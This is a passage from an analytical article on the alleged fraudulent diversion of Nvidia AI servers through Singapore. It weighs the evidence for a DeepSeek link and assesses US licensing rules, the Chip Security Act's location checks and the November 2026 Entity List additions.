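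Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement dated 23 December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and confirmed that there was no evidence of illicit chip transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Only Nvidia has publicly supported this. It said that claims of diversion by Megaspeed had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked", which is hard to reconcile with its decision to stop selling to the company. Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits to the data centres were routine monitoring. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the BIS visit, so US officials evidently did not think the visit had settled the matter.

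On 15 November 2026 Megaspeed repeated that its business was "legitimate and lawful" and said that Huang had left on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company has also hired an American law firm to take a census of its AI chips. The census could be strong evidence in Megaspeed's favour if the lawyers match serial numbers against every purchase, including those made through other companies. A count of the chips now in its data centres would prove much less, because it would not show how many there should be.

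### The DeepSeek question

In January 2025, DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with an AI model that performed close to the best American ones. The same month, the US began investigating whether DeepSeek had bought chips through Singapore. Singapore police carried out their raids a month later, and the timing made it easy to imagine that the raids were connected to DeepSeek.

The reported link between the case and DeepSeek is thin. On the day of the first charges, the Singapore broadcaster CNA said it understood that the cases were linked to the alleged movement of Nvidia chips, according to Newsio's *Malaysia will take necessary action if its companies are involved* (2025). News outlets use "understands" for information from unnamed sources. The claim as worded does not identify who received the chips. Later that March, Jaiswal (2025) wrote for Reuters, in *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor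 regulations under US pressure, FT reports*, that Singapore media had linked the case to a possible transfer of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. This claim is about the servers in the case, so it is more relevant than most claims about DeepSeek's chips. But it rests on unnamed sources, and none of the reported charges mentions DeepSeek.

Shanmugam said the case was "unrelated" to speculation about evading US controls, but he was explaining how the investigation began, not where the servers went, so his statement doesn't refute that speculation. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, he neither confirmed nor denied it. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs transcript, he replied that officials would be happy to share such information at an appropriate time if they had it, and that at that point they knew the servers had gone to Malaysia.

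Nvidia had offered a more direct denial a month before, which Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry relayed in its press statement explaining the 22% revenue figure. Nvidia said there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore. This was before the police raids, so Nvidia was not responding to evidence about these servers. It also had a commercial interest in the answer and limited means of knowing it, since the buyers dealt with Dell, Supermicro and Asus.

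DeepSeek's own account suggests that it did not train its V3 model on the Singapore servers. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company wrote that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous use. That many chips would fill 256 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with connections slow enough to comply with the October 2022 rule, so DeepSeek could have bought these chips legally until the rule's revision in late 2023. A company ordering servers for use in Singapore or Malaysia would have had little reason to choose the H800, because it could get the faster H100.

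But DeepSeek was describing how it trained one model, not listing all the chips it had, and its cost estimate left out earlier research and experiments. A company with smuggled chips would also have good reason not to mention them in a technical report. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek did not need the Singapore servers to train V3, but it could still have received them.

American allegations since then have mostly concerned DeepSeek's chips in general. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), the House Select Committee on China cited reports that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were by then restricted. That total could include H800s and other chips that Chinese companies bought before the restrictions applied. The committee also asked Nvidia for details of its sales in Southeast Asia, which suggests it was still looking for evidence of a route through the region.

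In June 2025, a senior State Department official made an allegation closer to the Singapore case, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. The region matches, as does the alleged method of buying through companies that hide the real user. However, the official did not name the companies or say whether the attempt had succeeded. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

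In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the United States barred from sale to China. The official did not explain how DeepSeek got the chips. If true, the claim would be evidence that DeepSeek obtained restricted chips, but the Singapore servers are an unlikely source. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity only around the end of 2024, and the alleged false statements ended in February 2025, so most of the servers in the case probably contained older chips. To link DeepSeek to the case, investigators would need evidence such as a record showing the serial number of one of these servers in a data centre that DeepSeek uses, and nobody has made such a record public.

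## How the case was used in the argument over stricter licensing

American lawmakers wanted stricter licensing of chip exports to Singapore at least four weeks before Singapore brought the first charges in the fraud case. On 29 January 2025, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), Republican chairman John Moolenaar and senior Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Michael Waltz, then the US national security adviser. They asked for stronger controls on shipments through countries with a high risk of diversion. They gave Singapore as an example, citing its 22% share of Nvidia's revenue, although they acknowledged that most of the shipments behind that share went to users elsewhere.

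They also wrote that "countries like Singapore" should face strict licensing requirements "absent a willingness to crack down" on transshipment to China. When the fraud charges came, supporters of licensing could cite them as evidence that servers were slipping through Singapore, while Singapore could offer them as proof that it was willing to crack down.

### The case reaches Washington

Some early accounts of the case went further than the charges. In March 2025, Gao and Hawkins wrote that the case was drawing attention to the role of Singapore-based entities in "channeling Nvidia chips to China", though prosecutors had not alleged any such channeling.

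The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reports that the select committee cited the Singapore arrests when it opened an inquiry into Nvidia in April 2025 (FDD, 2025). According to FDD, Singapore had arrested three people for violating US export controls, and they had allegedly sold Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But prosecutors accused the three men of fraud under Singapore law, and no reported charge mentions DeepSeek. The mistake may be the committee's or FDD's, but it matters for policy either way. If Singapore had caught people selling restricted chips to DeepSeek, that would be strong evidence that easy access to chips in Southeast Asia was helping a leading Chinese AI company. The actual charges support a narrower point, that large server makers relied on what their buyers told them.

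Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore and asked who was ultimately using the chips, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that, in Singapore's case, its products went to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, "not to China".

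That reply addresses the 22% figure but not the alleged fraud, because a chip that Nvidia accurately records as shipped to Taiwan can later arrive in Singapore inside a server.

Business and foreign policy groups drew milder lessons from the case. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore’s Investigation on AI Chip Smuggling Exposes Global Supply Chain Gaps* (2025) noted that Singapore had investigated independently. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discussed whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination.

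Much of the argument for stricter controls is about smuggling in general. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, offered a general "playbook" for preventing smuggling to China. The Singapore charges are one example of the problem such proposals address, but the proposals don't depend on them.

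### Would a licence have stopped the alleged scheme?

The best argument for licensing is that an end-user statement leaves the supplier relying on the buyer's word. If the US government had to approve each sale, an official could ask harder questions before the machines left the supplier.

The United States adopted this approach in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau justified this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries, and its summary of the rule does not mention the fraud case. The requirement, which took effect on 19 November, does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

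One objection to stricter licensing is that a buyer who lies to Dell can also lie on a licence application. If Aperia's officers falsely named the company as the end user on Dell's form, they could have done the same on a form for BIS, and a licensing official who only read the form would have been no harder to fool than Dell.

But BIS could have had two advantages over the suppliers. It would have received applications for sales by Dell, Supermicro and Asus, whereas each supplier knew only about its own sales. If one small company kept applying for more servers, an official could have asked where it was installing them and who was paying for the electricity. BIS can also refuse a sale without proving fraud, and it doesn't lose revenue by refusing.

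The new rule also covers transfers within a country. Aperia International allegedly resold 917 servers within Singapore. If those servers held controlled chips and no US-owned company was the user, each resale would now need an American licence, as would moving the servers to Malaysia. If a trader ignored the requirement, American prosecutors could charge that as an offence even if they couldn't show that the servers had reached China. They would still need evidence and defendants from abroad, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

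Another part of the rule bears on Li Ming's alleged explanation to Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would lease its servers to other companies. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, so a supplier that heard Li's explanation today would have to ask who would rent the servers.

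Stricter licensing depends on BIS having enough staff to examine applications closely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained" and says this has made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible. A licence requirement for five countries adds to the agency's work. If officials approve most applications after a quick look, the requirement will delay honest buyers without stopping dishonest ones from getting servers.

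### The cost to honest buyers

The chip industry was complaining about this burden before the fraud case began. In January 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) objected to "onerous licensing requirements" in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have introduced licensing worldwide. That rule was much broader than the one BIS adopted in 2026, but the complaint applies to both. A Singapore bank that wants servers for its own data centre now needs American permission, while an American cloud company in Singapore may not.

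Singapore's government has concentrated on keeping chips available to legitimate businesses. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, sought "trusted access" for them (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). On 17 November she met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could manage the effect on transshipment and was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

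Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out the region's data centre boom". Part of that damage would come from the limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and is difficult to separate from the damage caused by licensing. Data centre operators were still working out the effects. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was only interim, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

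Singapore also argues that it already acts against dishonest companies. Wong promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to get round foreign controls or break its own laws, and offered to help American officials carry out checks there. The fraud case largely supports him, because police started the investigation without an American request and the main charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

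But the case is less reassuring about prevention. Police carried out their raids about 15 months after the earliest alleged false statements, and they needed an anonymous tip to start investigating. By then the servers had gone to Malaysia. The threat of prison may deter some people, but a prosecution can't bring the servers back. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked whether Singapore was willing to crack down, but detecting diversion in time seems to be the harder problem.

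### Similar cases in the United States and Taiwan

Two other prosecutions suggest that the alleged method is not unique to Singapore. This matters because one fraud would be a weak reason to impose licensing on five countries.

The Singapore case, the American case against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, and the Taiwanese case over 130 Supermicro servers all involve an alleged scheme to hide the real destination or user. Liaw denies the charges, but one of his co-defendants has pleaded guilty, so at least one part of this pattern no longer rests on allegations alone.

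Unlike Singapore's prosecutors, those in the other two cases allege that servers went to China. The American case also concerns someone inside the supplier, and asking buyers better questions may do little good if one of the supplier's own senior people is helping them. Requiring a government licence would put the decision outside the company, but the forged inspection records alleged in Taiwan suggest that a buyer could still deceive officials who relied on documents.

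The cases therefore make it more plausible that false paperwork is regularly used to divert AI servers. They provide little evidence of how common this is, and no evidence of where the servers in the Singapore case went.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Some American lawmakers would rather require chips to provide evidence of their location. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "location verification" on covered chips. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* adds that exporters would have to report to BIS any problems such as disabled tracking.

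In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) favours locating chips by how long they take to reply, a method developers have demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it can produce. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres, since the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could be in a data centre in southern Malaysia but not in one in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Slow equipment can only make a chip look further away than it is.

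If the servers in the Singapore case had contained such chips, the checks would have been most useful after the servers reached Malaysia. If the chips had then started replying from much further away, or stopped replying, officials could have begun asking questions within days. If the servers had stayed in Malaysia, the checks could have removed much of the suspicion that they had gone to China. The checks would not have exposed the alleged lie when Aperia placed its orders. They would also have missed the resale of the 917 servers within Singapore, because the machines could have changed hands without moving far.

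Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of the company's chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. This was a weak argument even then, because without a way to locate chips after sale, Nvidia might have seen no evidence even if smuggling was common. The guilty plea in the American case weakened the argument further.

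Supporters of location checks do not necessarily want stricter licensing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without the checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and looser exports, which allow diversion. It says American companies could export more with the checks in place. On this view, location checks are partly a substitute for the kind of country-wide licensing that BIS introduced in November.

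The Singapore case does not seem to have driven the bill's progress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment gave the effort "new urgency". In July, when the bill was still a proposal, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators might add it to the annual defence policy bill.

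### What became of the other proposals

The AI Diffusion Rule never affected this trade. BIS published it in January 2025, said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule for Malaysia and Thailand. The department did not adopt the draft at the time, but the November 2026 rule covers both countries.

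Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit before exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for one, but Malaysian officials can now act against unlicensed exports under Malaysian law without having to enforce an American rule. The permit requirement would have applied at the point where the public trail of the Singapore servers ends. According to Ang, the Malaysian trade ministry was checking with customs in November 2026 whether companies had re-exported any chips and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully.

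| Measure | Latest known status | Where it could have affected the alleged scheme | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawn November 2026, never enforced | Purchase from the supplier | Came near the end of the alleged scheme |
| Draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand | Not adopted in 2025; both countries included in the November 2026 rule | Shipment to Malaysia | Would not have covered purchases for use in Singapore |
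| Malaysian export permit | Introduced July 2025 | Any departure from Malaysia | Smugglers may not apply |
| US licences for five countries | In force since 19 November 2026 | Purchase, resale and shipment to Malaysia | Buyers can lie to BIS too |
| Chip Security Act | Still a bill in July 2026 | Any journey beyond Malaysia | Does not identify the user |
| Entity List | Seven companies added November 2026 | Sales involving a listed company | Does not catch unlisted or hidden parties |

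### The Entity List rule of November 2026

BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export regulations, not just AI chips, and officials will presume they should refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), but did not say that diversion had taken place.

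A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activity against US security or foreign policy interests. It does not have to hold a trial or give the company notice. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed a particular offence. The standards differ because a listing is meant to prevent future harm rather than punish a past offence.

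The United States listed Megaspeed nine months after Singapore police had found insufficient evidence that its former chief executive had committed an offence over the server declarations. The two decisions are compatible because listing a company requires less evidence than proving a crime. This lower standard lets officials act sooner, but it also means that they can seriously damage an innocent company's business. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

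Politics also affects who gets listed and when. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Megaspeed was not yet on the list, and Senator Pete Ricketts asked why the Commerce Department had taken so long, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The same report says the Trump administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A company's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that officials consider it safe.

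None of the seven companies is a defendant in the Singapore fraud case. Even if BIS had listed the eventual user of Aperia's servers in 2023, Dell would have checked the name on the end-user statement, a name prosecutors allege was false.
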